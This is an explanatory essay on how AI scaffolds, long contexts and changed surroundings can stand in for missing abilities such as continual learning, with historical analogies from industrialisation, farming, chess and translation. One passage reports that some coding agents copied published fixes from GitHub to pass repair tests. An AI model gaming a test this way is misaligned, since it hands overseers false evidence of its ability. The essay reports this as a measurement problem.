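# Functional substitutes in forecasts of AI's impact

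## What a functional substitute is

A software engineer who joins a large company usually needs months to learn its codebase, the code behind its products. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software, has no experience at the company, but it reads the codebase at the start of a task and then does work that a new employee would need those months to prepare for. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, drew this comparison in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that a human expects to spend six months getting to know the code, whereas "the model just did it in the context".

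The agent did not learn the codebase the way the employee does. When the session ends, its underlying model is the same as before, and the next session begins with more reading. The company still gets its software changed. This arrangement is a functional substitute because it produces a capability's consequences, over some range of tasks, without the capability. A literal capability is an ability that the system itself has, in the sense meant by a forecast or rule. Here the capability is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training. A consequence is whatever follows in the world once somebody can use the ability, such as a repaired program or a job that an employer no longer fills.

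The distinction matters because many forecasts of AI's effects, and many safety rules for AI, are tied to a particular ability. A forecaster estimates when AI will be able to learn on the job or work without supervision, and expects the effects to follow. A company promises extra precautions once a model reaches a stated level of skill. If a substitute produces the same effects first, they will arrive earlier than forecast, and possibly before the precautions are in place. If the substitute falls short, the forecast dates may still be about right.

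### The model, its scaffold and the organisation

A language model is a program that computes what is likely to follow a given stretch of text. It writes answers, plans and code by repeating that step. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that ordinarily stay fixed once people start using the model. Any information needed for a particular job must therefore be in the weights already or be supplied through the context window, the text and other input that the model can process at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, though of a kind "a little weaker and a little short term".

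On its own, a model only produces output. To turn it into an agent, engineers run it in a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool such as a file editor or a command line, and receives the result. The software around this loop is called the scaffold, or harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as supplying the tools and determining what stays in the context window, how errors are returned to the model and when a run stops.

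"AI can do this job" may refer to the model alone or to the model with its scaffold, which is what a customer gets when buying a coding agent. It may also refer to an organisation that uses both, with staff who choose the tasks, check the results and take responsibility for them. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a claim that is true of the organisation can be false of the model.

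The gap between a model and the same model with its scaffold used to be easy to see. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists reported success rates at software repair for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that range from 23.2% in one scaffold to 38.8% in another. Better models mattered at least as much. In the same survey, success rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when engineers replaced one Claude model with a later one and kept the scaffold.

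Two studies from October 2026 complicate the picture for current systems. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest repair tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. No scaffold led consistently. Where Liu and Han found an effect, its direction depended on the model. The OpenCode scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

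Li and colleagues found larger differences between scaffolds. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a scaffold called OpenHands and 19 in a leaner one called PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI, so the models' ranking reversed. That reversal is uncertain, because Claude led by only five tasks in OpenHands, the scores came from single runs, and Liu and Han show that repeated runs can differ by a few tasks. Claude's drop of 17 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance. The two studies used different tasks and scaffolds, which may explain some of their disagreement, but in both, a scaffold's value depended on the model used with it.

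The command-line data include a small functional substitute, a scaffold that made up for part of a weakness that a more reliable model would not have had. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, often issues malformed tool calls. The OpenHands scaffold ends a run after repeated identical failures. Across the study's three benchmarks, it ended 48 runs in which Kimi kept sending an edit command without the content to be written. In openJiuwen, a scaffold that handles such errors better, Kimi solved 29% of the command-line tasks, against 11% in OpenHands, although it was equally error-prone in both.

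The answer changes again at the level of the organisation. Amodei told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, and in the same conversation put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%. Both can be true because the model with its scaffold has taken over one task for those engineers, while coding is only one of many steps in the company's work. A forecaster who heard only the first statement would greatly overestimate the overall speed-up.

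### Four measures of a substitute

Asking how good a substitute an arrangement is, and for what, is more useful than asking whether it counts as one. Four measures are mostly enough to judge this.

Coverage is the share of the capability's uses in which the substitute delivers the same result. Suppose a capability has uses numbered 1 to *n*. Give each use a weight *w*, and let *s* be 1 where the substitute can deliver the same result and 0 where it cannot. Then

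coverage = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

A substitute's score depends on the weight given to each use. An economist might weight uses by the wages people earn from them, and a safety official by the harm they could do, so the same substitute could score high on one scale and low on the other. Reading the files covers much of what a software engineer learns on the job, because so much of it is in the files. It covers less of what Patel's video editors learn, because that is largely the taste of one employer and one audience, and nobody has written most of it down.

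A test score can badly overstate coverage. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Copying a published repair can pass the test, but it doesn't help with a fault that nobody has repaired yet, which is the only kind a company would pay to have fixed. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access.

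Reliability is how often the substitute delivers the result within the range it covers. Multiplying it by coverage gives the share of all uses in which the substitute delivers the result. For example, a substitute that covers 60% of uses and works nine times in ten within that range delivers in 54% of all uses. Averages can mislead here as well. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in three runs of one scaffold, but a user can't predict from these similar totals which task will fail next. That may not matter much if someone can easily check each result, but it can rule the substitute out if one unnoticed failure would be ruinous.

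Cost covers everything the arrangement consumes, including the time of people who prepare the work or correct it. The computing bill alone can vary widely between scaffolds. In command-line tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of tasks at $4.66 a task in the PI scaffold, and 52% at $19.94 a task in another. An arrangement can match every result of an ability and still change nothing if hiring a person is cheaper.

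Dependence on outside support, such as written records, a test suite, a person on call or a tidy environment, is the hardest of the four to quantify. Patel raised this kind of dependence in his reply to Amodei. He suggested that the codebase serves as "an external scaffold of memory" and doubted that many other jobs have one. Whether notes and long contexts can substitute for learning on the job more widely is a separate dispute. Some support goes unnoticed until it is missing. PI's command line, for example, has no default time limit, and in 34 of the runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished.

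Improving one measure can worsen another. Adding a human reviewer increases reliability, but also cost and dependence. Restricting an agent to the tasks it handles well makes it more reliable but reduces its coverage.

### Defining advanced AI by ability or by effect

Researchers have long had two ways to say what they mean by advanced AI, and functional substitutes fall into the space between them.

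The more familiar way to define advanced AI is by its abilities. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task that a human can. A more recent definition is based on scores in ten domains of human cognition. Google DeepMind's researchers grade general systems on a scale that compares them with people. According to a summary by the research group Convergence Analysis, a "competent" system on this scale does better than at least half of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" does better than 99% of them.

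The other way is to define AI by its effect. Karnofsky (2016) wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which was more interested in how much AI might matter than in whether machines would resemble minds. Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, for example by speeding up a few important sciences. Karnofsky also expected many paths to such a transition, and gave that as a reason to think it had a real chance of coming within 20 years.

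But the same essay then gives a second, more detailed definition, which again refers to abilities. AI can qualify by doing the work behind most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, "unaided" and at a cost in the range of human pay. It can also qualify by carrying out all the necessary functions of human scientists in developing a world-changing technology, again unaided by humans. Karnofsky added "unaided" to the clause on scientists to distinguish future systems from those of 2016, and acknowledged that people and machines working together might make faster progress than machines alone. He also noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

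The difference between the two definitions is large for functional substitutes. If AI systems needed human help at one step in every twenty but still set off a new industrial revolution, they would meet the first definition. They would fail the detailed definition's two clauses about unaided work, and so would meet that definition only if the technology driving the change were itself centred on AI. A forecaster who adopts the word "transformative" for its focus on effects, but then estimates when AI could do most jobs unaided, is forecasting an ability instead of an effect.

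*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) goes further in arguing for a focus on AI's effects. It argues that terms such as "human-level AI" direct attention to systems that resemble people, when very different systems could change society as much. It notes that in 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, discussed machines able to perform any human function in an organisation, in purely economic terms. The paper's own examples of how AI could bring about the largest changes include many separate AI services that together do most jobs, and systems that improve through research in which people still take part. Both would be functional substitutes for a single machine with general intelligence.

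They also saw that "transformative" was vague, and split it into three levels, all of which involve practically irreversible change. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would change life as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Effect-based terms are harder to apply before a model's release than ability-based ones. Developers can test a model for an ability before releasing it, but its effect on society appears only afterwards and depends on how fast people adopt the technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone dealt with this by defining their levels by AI's potential for impact. Someone must still judge which systems have that potential, and the available evidence will mostly be about what the systems can do.

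### Functional alternatives in sociology

The idea that different things can serve the same function is much older than AI, and sociologists gave it its most careful early statement. In the 1920s the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski held that every custom, object and belief in a society fulfils some vital function and is an indispensable part of the whole. Emmet (1967), in *Functionalism in Sociology*, points out that this is ambiguous. Malinowski might have meant that the society could not do without the need being met, or that it could not do without the particular custom that met it, making the custom indispensable in the sense of "not admitting of a substitute".

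In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, first published in 1949, the American sociologist Robert Merton separated two claims: that a society must somehow perform certain functions, and that it must perform them through its existing institutions. Questioning the second claim leads to what Merton called "functional alternatives, equivalents or substitutes". *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words* includes the general rule, which he called a major theorem: just as one item may have several functions, "so may the same function be diversely fulfilled by alternative items". Elwell's *Merton on Structural Functionalism* recounts the example of marriage: Americans mostly choose spouses through romantic love, but parents can make the choice, and so can families seeking an economic alliance. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron later took a similar approach to countries that industrialised late.

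Forecasters who say that AI cannot transform an industry until it can learn on the job may be repeating Malinowski's ambiguity. The industry may need workers who know its particular circumstances, but it does not follow that AI must acquire this knowledge by learning as people do.

However, the first half of Merton's theorem is that one item can have several functions, so a replacement for one of them may leave the rest undone. An employee who spends six months learning a codebase also learns which colleagues to ask and which parts of the program people avoid changing. An agent that reads the files replaces the first kind of learning but perhaps not the others, in which case its coverage, in the sense used above, is incomplete.

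Merton also denied that substitutes are always available. The parts of a society depend on one another, and this "structural constraint" limits which alternatives will work. According to *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, people who forget this constraint fall into utopian thinking and assume they can remove one element of a society without changing the rest.

### The argument in four premises

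Put together, these ideas yield an argument against forecasts that wait for an ability:

1. Impact follows from the results that a system delivers, not from how it produces them.
2. More than one method can produce most results.
3. People with something to gain look for the cheapest method.
4. Some substitute becomes good enough before the literal capability arrives.

Therefore a forecast that dates the impact by the capability's arrival dates it too late.

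Miessler (2025) states the first premise bluntly in the blog post *Functional vs. Technical AGI*. Miessler's "technical AGI" can truly generalise to problems it has never encountered, while "functional AGI" can merely replace a knowledge worker of 2022. An employer who could buy functional AGI would not care if it consisted of 319 separate models in an elaborate arrangement, and neither would the worker it replaced. Miessler expects functional AGI to come first.

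The second premise is Merton's theorem applied to tasks. It resembles multiple realizability, an idea in the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* (1998) explains this as the view that different physical kinds can realise the same mental state, such as pain. But a creature whose pain has an unfamiliar physical basis is still in pain, whereas a functional substitute, by definition, lacks the capability whose results it produces.

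The amount of effort that goes into scaffolds is some evidence for the third premise. Liu and Han report that popular scaffolds put out more than two releases a day, and that most of the changes concern prompts, tools and context handling. Developers can do all of this work without waiting for a new model.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If every substitute remained too narrow or too expensive, the other three could still be true, but the forecasters who wait for the capability would be right. "Good enough" also has to mean good enough for a stated consequence, since a substitute may have the coverage to raise a company's sales long before it can run the company. Amodei told Patel, for example, that existing training methods and learning within the context window would suffice for trillions of dollars in revenue, even if continual learning never came.

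The four premises leave out a condition about timing. Convergence Analysis observes that the date developers build a transformative system is not the date it transforms society, and the delay may be different for a substitute than for the real ability. Let the capability arrive in year *C* and take *c* years to spread, and let the substitute become good enough in year *S* and take *s* years to spread. The impact then comes in the earlier of *C* + *c* and *S* + *s*. A substitute that depends on outside support may spread slowly, because each customer has to build the support first. If the substitute is ready in 2027 and needs five years to spread, while the capability arrives in 2029 and needs two, the capability brings the impact in 2031 and the substitute doesn't bring it forward. If the substitute needs only two years, the impact comes in 2029, two years earlier than a forecast based only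 on the capability would predict.

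## How earlier technologies got round missing abilities

Earlier technologies can be used to test two of the four premises: that most results can be achieved in more than one way, and that people with something to gain look for the cheapest way. The cases range from national economies to a variety of tomato. In each, an ability seemed necessary for some result, and people tried to get the result without it. Some attempts took decades, and several failed.

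### Industrialising without Britain's advantages

Britain industrialised first, in the late eighteenth century, and had several things that other countries lacked, including private savings to invest, people ready to work for wages, experienced entrepreneurs and productive farms. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that latecomers could industrialise without first acquiring these things, by finding replacements for them. In his account, the further behind a country was (the more "backward", in his term), the more drastic its replacements were. He quoted Marx's remark that less developed countries could see their future in more developed ones, and considered it only half true.

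Capital is the clearest example. British firms could largely finance their growth from private funds and their own profits. In Germany, which Gerschenkron ranked as moderately backward, large investment banks supplied the money. Russia's banks were too weak for this, so in the 1890s the state subsidised firms, placed orders with them and built railways. St John (2021), in *Gerschenkron’s Model of Industrialization in the Context of Economic Backwardness*, describes other substitutes in Gerschenkron's theory. Russia had many peasants but few people used to factory discipline, so its factories relied more on machines. Capable managers were also scarce, so the country built large plants that needed fewer of them.

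Growth was fast once it began. St John puts industrial growth at 2–3% a year for Britain during its Industrial Revolution, about 6% for Germany and 8% for Russia in the 1890s. Output doubles in 28 years at 2.5% a year and in nine years at 8%. The substitutes don't explain all of this growth, because latecomers could also copy better technology than Britain had started with.

Some of the substitutes faded as the missing conditions appeared. German firms grew rich enough to finance more of their own investment, and in Russia's second burst of growth, from 1906 to 1914, banks took over part of the state's role. Gerschenkron concluded that the supposed prerequisite of industrial development "comes into being as its effect", so a substitute may help to create the condition it replaces.

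Historians disagree about how much of German industry the banks reached. Munro (2013), in *German Banking and Commercial-Financial Organization*, lists eight leading investment banks, founded between 1848 and 1881, and argues that they filled a real gap. Until 1870 most German states were reluctant to permit companies with limited liability, and the country had no significant organised stock exchange. But the banks mattered mainly in transport, mining, metals and electrical goods, and many firms, especially in chemicals, never turned to them. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Universal Banks and German Industrialization*, argue for a smaller role. They say the banks had their distinctive relationship only with joint-stock companies, whereas other kinds of firm owned the vast majority of Germany's industrial capital before 1914. Fohlin (1998), in *Financial System Structure and Industrialization*,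 adds that the central features of this kind of banking arose late in German industrialisation, if at all. Munro thinks that most economic historians still side with Gerschenkron. Even so, the banks' coverage was low when weighted by capital, though it may have been high in the heavy industries that needed the most money at once.

Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, made what he believed was the first quantitative test of Gerschenkron's theory. Gerschenkron had claimed that the further behind a country was when its rapid growth began, the faster its manufacturing would grow, the larger its plants would be, and the more it would stress producers' goods, such as machinery, over consumer goods. He also claimed that consumption would rise more slowly in such countries, special institutions would play a greater part, and rising farm productivity would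 contribute less. Barsby tested the claims about manufacturing growth, producers' goods and farm productivity.

Barsby's test covered France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Russia. He ranked them by income per head, by the share of workers in farming and by how late their rapid growth began, using England as the standard for income and farming. He then compared these rankings with rankings by outcome, using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. According to Gardiner (2022), *How far can Gerschenkron’s theory of Economic Backwardness be applied...?*, a school prize essay that follows Barsby's method, the countries conformed to Gerschenkron's theory on manufacturing growth and producers' goods, but not on farm productivity.

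One of Barsby's figures weakens the support that the finding on producers' goods gives Gerschenkron. The rank correlation between a country's lateness and its share of producers' goods at the start of rapid growth was 0.94, so the two rankings of the six countries differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Late countries already leaned towards machinery and similar goods before their growth accelerated, so they can't have adopted the whole pattern as a means of accelerating. Barsby saw a "gradual assimilation of technology" in the earlier period.

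Barsby also left out the institutions, and so did not test whether banks or governments had stood in for private capital. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, attempted this for banks in eight countries. On Gerschenkron's theory, banks should have mattered little in England, which could do without them, a great deal in moderately backward countries, and less in the most backward ones, where only the state was strong enough. Good compared bank assets with national product over the 20 years after rapid growth began. The ratio rose by 6.3% a year in Germany and 4.8% in Belgium, against 2.4% in England and 1.3% in Russia. This fits the theory, although France, at 2.0%, does not. But the ratio at the end of the period contradicts the theory, since it was only 0.16 in Germany, against 0.30 in England and 0.23 in Russia. German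 banks had grown quickly from a very small base, either because they were driving industrialisation or because they were catching up with it. Good thought the theory might survive if the banks' main contribution was business guidance, which the size of their assets would not measure.

The pattern may also be limited to Europe. Gerschenkron warned in 1967 against applying his model worldwide, and Gardiner reports that Barsby's second study, in 1973, found that it did not extend to non-European countries. Gardiner reached the same result for five such countries, using rough data. The evidence within Europe is more favourable. In *European Patterns of Development in Historical Perspective*, Prados de la Escosura (2007) used data on 18 countries from 1850 to 1990, and the results tend to confirm that latecomers developed differently, though possibly for reasons other than substitution.

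St John objects that nobody can call one thing a substitute for another without knowing what the other did, and historians still disagree about why Britain industrialised. If private capital was never essential, the German banks did not replace anything essential. St John also complains that the theory doesn't explain who chose the substitutes or how they knew what was missing. The theory relies heavily on governments and bankers who were determined to catch up, partly for status and military strength. The case is therefore better evidence that several methods can produce the same result than that people find the cheapest one.

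### Changing the surroundings instead of the machine

In 1960 the editors of a volume on management asked Herbert Simon whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) revisits his answer. Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. He expected them to match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, and the eyes, hands and legs later.

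But Simon treated how firms would use such machines as a separate question, which depended on comparative advantage. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic, but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms will then use computers mainly for arithmetic, and the share of stenographers among their employees will rise, even though computers are faster at both tasks.

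Simon also wrote that engineers can make a machine work in a complex and changing world either by making it flexible or by simplifying and stabilising its surroundings. Langlois illustrates this with the crossing of North America. Early explorers relied on human legs, which can manage almost any ground. A steam locomotive is much faster but cannot cross rough terrain, so railway companies laid tracks and removed nearly all the variation from its path. An assembly line works on the same principle. It is fast because the same part always arrives at the same place, but it depends on people nearby, from maintenance workers to managers, to deal with anything unexpected. Simon thought that work would shift towards these roles, and towards design and personal service.

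Langlois judged that Simon's 1960 predictions had held up "remarkably well". He meant chiefly the division of labour between people and machines, since in 2002 computers still could not match people at creative decisions or open-ended problems. Simon was badly wrong about when computers would gain these abilities, but he was right about much of what would happen to work. Firms didn't need a machine that could think like a clerk once they had turned much of the clerk's work into a fixed procedure. His assessment is a historian's judgement, since Langlois does not count the jobs that Simon's essay should have predicted.

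Langlois drew a general rule from robotics research, that it is "almost always cheaper" to make an environment less demanding than to build a machine that can adapt to a complex one. He notes that the rule has a limit, because machines in a controlled environment can handle variety only if it comes from a known list, like the processors and drives on offer to someone ordering a Dell computer. He also expected that building machines that do a narrow set of things well would continue to make economic sense. The commercial success of general-purpose language models since then counts against that expectation.

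The economist David Autor named this practice environmental control. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Drivers can't state all the rules they follow, so programmers can't write those rules into software. One solution is to change the task until it no longer requires the unstated knowledge. Car factories, for example, use robots to fit windscreens because every car arrives in the same condition and position. Repair companies send technicians to do a similar job, since a damaged car on a driveway could be in almost any state.

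Roads are Autor's largest example. Cars can't cross most natural ground, so people levelled and paved it. In 1904, only about 7% of the roughly two million miles of rural road in the United States had any improved surface. By the time Autor was writing, roads, car parks and other hard surfaces covered about 43,000 square miles of the 48 contiguous states, nearly the area of Ohio. Cars transformed transport without gaining a horse's ability to cross a field, but the substitute depended on enormous outside support, much of it at public expense, and took most of a century to build.

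Warehouses changed faster. In a conventional one, workers walk among the shelves to find, recognise and grasp thousands of different products. Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, put the products on uniform, freestanding racks. Low motorised carts drive under a rack, lift it and carry it across a level floor to a worker, who takes the item marked by a laser pointer. The carts never have to recognise or grip a product. Amazon had about 15,000 of them at the end of 2014, and by mid-2025 it had deployed a million robots of several types. In the system that Autor described, workers no longer had to walk among the shelves, but they still did all the handling, and he knew of no robot that could replace them at a reasonable cost.

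Autor contrasted environmental control with machine learning, in which a program infers the unstated rules from examples. In 2014 he found the results inconsistent, and computer scientists disagreed about how far the method could go. Machine learning has since improved a lot, so engineers may no longer need to simplify some of the tasks they once had to.

### A tomato bred for the machine

California's processing tomatoes, which are used in products such as sauce and ketchup, are an example of environmental control applied to a plant. A human picker sees which fruit is ripe, takes it without crushing it, and returns days later for the rest. To copy this, an engineer in the 1940s would have needed a machine that could recognize ripe fruit and handle it gently. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, and Coby Lorenzen, an agricultural engineer there, found a way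 to harvest tomatoes without either ability. Lorenzen's harvester cut the whole plant off at the ground and shook it until the fruit fell. This destroyed the plant, so the machine could pass only once. Hanna therefore bred a tomato that ripened almost all at once, came off the vine easily, and was tough enough to withstand the harvester.

The breeding and engineering took more than a decade, but the machines then spread quickly. They harvested 1–2% of California's processing tomatoes in 1963 and about 95% in 1968. At the end of 1964, the US government closed the bracero programme, which had supplied growers with Mexican farm workers. The machines were also improving in these years, so the loss of labour may not explain all of the change. Still, the timing supports the premise about cost, because most growers did not use the harvester while hand-picking was cheap and adopted it when workers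 became scarce.

Harvesting the new tomato still required judgement about ripeness. A dozen or so workers rode on each of the early machines and threw out green or damaged fruit, until electronic sorters took over much of that job in the 1970s. Tomatoes for the fresh market were still largely picked by hand, because shoppers tolerate less damage than sauce makers do.

The harvester also reduced the number of tomato growers, because it was expensive and suited only large farms. The political theorist Langdon Winner reports that the number in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. A gentle mechanical hand might not have had this effect, so a forecaster who correctly predicted mechanical harvesting but imagined a robot picker could easily have missed it.

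### Chess without a chess player's understanding

Many early AI researchers chose chess as a test because playing it well seemed to require thought. In 1958 Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. According to Langlois, he later counted this as his one failed prediction, and said it was off "by only a factor of 4".

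The mathematician Claude Shannon had outlined the main options in 1950. A chess program could examine every legal move to a fixed depth, or only a few promising moves, as strong players appear to. Shannon favoured the second approach because the number of positions grows so fast with depth. If each position offers *b* legal moves, a program that examines them all must consider *b* to the power *d* positions to look *d* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. With 30 legal moves and a depth of six, that is 729 million positions.

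Alpha-beta pruning and faster hardware made exhaustive search practical. With alpha-beta pruning, the program abandons a line of play once it has proved that the line can't affect its choice. If it happens to try the best moves first, it examines only about twice *b* to the power *d*/2 positions, or 54,000 in this example, and chooses the same move as a full search would. In 1973 the programmers of a leading chess program at Northwestern University switched from selective to exhaustive search, and their programs dominated computer chess for much of the decade. In 1983 Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Labs that examined about 160,000 positions a second, reached master level. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, had meanwhile spent many years on a program meant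 to reason like a master, but it never became a serious competitor.

Deep Blue relied on speed and on knowledge that people who understood chess had put into it by hand. It scored positions by some 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

Even so, Deep Blue's victory brought little of what people had expected to follow. A program that won by thinking as people do might also have been useful for medicine or business planning, but Deep Blue could only play chess, so its coverage of those broader uses was close to zero. Anyone who had treated the championship as a sign of approaching general intelligence would have been misled.

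The method didn't extend to the board game Go either. Go offers around 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had found a simple way to score a position. In 1997 the best programs still lost to good amateurs. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined search with learned judgements of which positions were promising, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A year later, and about 20 years after brute-force search had first won a match against the world chess champion, the company's AlphaZero used learned judgement to beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

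### Translation without meaning

For a long time it seemed that machines would have to understand text to translate it, as human translators do. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued for this in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader has to know the usual sizes of boxes and writing pens to see that "pen" here means a child's enclosure. Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a machine all such knowledge, and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach.

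In the late 1980s researchers at IBM tried to translate from French using only statistics. Their main resource was the record of Canada's parliament, which exists in both languages. For a French sentence *f*, the program looked for the English sentence *e* that gave the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The first term is the probability of the English sentence *e*, which the program estimated from how often short sequences of words occur in English text. The second is the probability that *e* would be translated as *f*, which it estimated from pairs of sentences in the parliamentary record. By Bayes' rule, the *e* with the highest product of these two terms is the most probable English source of *f*. The program had no representation of what either sentence meant. In a 1990 trial with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it translated 48% of 73 sentences acceptably.

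Statistical translation took about 15 years, and far more text and computing power, to reach the public. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006 and had moved all its language pairs to the method by the end of 2007. In 2014 Autor described such tools as "uncannily accurate at times; typically, only so-so; and occasionally, unfathomable". In 2016 Google's service translated more than 100 billion words a day for over 500 million users. Most needed only the gist of a web page or message and could tolerate mistakes.

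The statistical method was too unreliable for much professional work. It also needed large amounts of translated text, which many languages lack, and it struggled with pairs such as English and Japanese, whose word order differs greatly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 51,000 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2008 and about 68,000 in 2016, when free machine translation was already widely available. In late 2016 Google began replacing the statistical system with neural networks, which it said made 60% fewer errors on several major language pairs. Neural networks take account of whole sentences, whereas the older system pieced together short phrases, though it is disputed whether the networks understand what they translate. The statistical substitute had lasted about a decade. It made cheap, rough translation available early, but people still did most of the work that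 demanded accuracy.

### Substitutes that stalled

Expert systems, the great commercial hope of AI in the 1980s, were meant to use written rules in place of the judgement that specialists acquire through years of practice. Programmers interviewed an expert, turned the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and had a computer apply them.

MYCIN, a Stanford system from the 1970s with around 500 rules, recommended treatment for serious infections. In an evaluation published in 1979, specialists who didn't know who had made each recommendation judged 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for members of the Stanford medical faculty. On this narrow test of reliability, MYCIN was at least as good as the medical judgment it substituted for. But doctors never used it in routine care, because a consultation meant answering a long series of typed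 questions, the program had no connection to patients' records, and it was unclear who would be responsible for a mistake.

In 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, began using a rule-based program called XCON to check orders and work out how the parts of each machine should fit together. The company credited it with savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. The job suited rules because every part came from a catalogue, which is the kind of variety that Langlois thought machines could handle. But the catalogue kept changing, and XCON grew from fewer than 1,000 rules to more than 6,000 by 1987. A staff of programmers had to change about half of the rules every year to keep up with new parts, which an experienced employee would have learned about on the job.

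Attempts to widen the range of hand-written rules did worse. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that expert systems lacked. Its staff entered millions of statements over the next four decades. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never became the general foundation for AI that Lenat had hoped for. The market for expert systems shrank in the late 1980s.

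The automat was a failed attempt at environmental control in restaurants. Customers put coins in a slot and took a dish from a small compartment with a glass door, which kitchen workers refilled. The first American automat opened in 1902, and the format was popular for decades, but the last one closed in 1991. Langlois writes that the automat "failed miserably" to displace waiters, and notes that personal service means dealing with other people, the least predictable environment of all. Delivering a plate is only part of a waiter's job, just as learning the code is only part of what a new software engineer does in the first six months.

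Researchers tried the same kind of solution for lettuce as for tomatoes, in the same state and at about the same time. In the 1960s and 1970s they built harvesters that tested each head for firmness, some by pressing it and others with X-rays or gamma rays. The prototypes worked, but growers kept their hand crews. Heads of lettuce in one field mature at different times, and they have to look fresh when they reach the shop. Breeders could not remove these constraints as they had for sauce tomatoes, and growers could still find enough workers.

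### Why remembered cases give no base rate

We can't tell from these cases how often substitutes work, because they are not a random sample. People write histories of the tomato harvester because it changed an industry. Most failed attempts end as a prototype or a cancelled project, and few people hear of them.

Selective recording can greatly distort the apparent success rate of substitutes. Suppose engineers try 100 substitutes and ten succeed. If historians record nine of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures, half of the 18 recorded cases will be successes, although the true success rate was 10%. A reader cannot correct the figure without knowing how many failures went unrecorded.

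Gerschenkron based his theory mainly on countries that found substitutes, so it can describe how they did it but can't be used to estimate how likely a country without capital is to find one. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, observes that there have been many failures of economic development and that they now seem more important than they once did. Gerschenkron did treat Austria as a failed case, but it was not central to his theory.

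A selection of examples can also leave out successes. Autor remarks that many examples of environmental control are so familiar that people overlook them, and few people think of a road as compensating for something cars can't do. Opinions about which abilities are necessary also change. After Deep Blue, it became common to say that chess had never required real intelligence. Someone listing substitutes today might leave chess out for that reason, although experts in 1958 would have put it near the top.

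A base rate for substitutes would require forecasts, written down in advance, that each named an ability as necessary for some result. Researchers would then record whether the result arrived, whether it came before the ability, and how much of the expected range it covered. The closest evidence in these cases is a 1995 survey of expert systems by Grandon Gill, an information-systems researcher. Gill followed up commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s and found that about a third were still thriving in 1992, while companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse. This happened more often because the developers had left, users had never accepted the system or the company's priorities had changed than because of technical or economic failure. The survey covers only one technology and only systems that were actually built, so a third may well be too high for substitutes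 in general.

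## Whether a supported system has the ability

People disagree about whether an AI agent has an ability if it relies on notes, search tools and instructions around the model. The question didn't arise for the tomato harvester, which plainly couldn't judge ripeness. But an agent's supports are software, like the model, and a customer often can't tell which part produced a result. Some researchers think these supports mostly hide what the model lacks, and that forecasters who overlook this will misjudge when AGI will arrive. An older argument in philosophy is that a support that is always there is as much a part of the system as anything inside it.

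### Ten domains and a zero for memory

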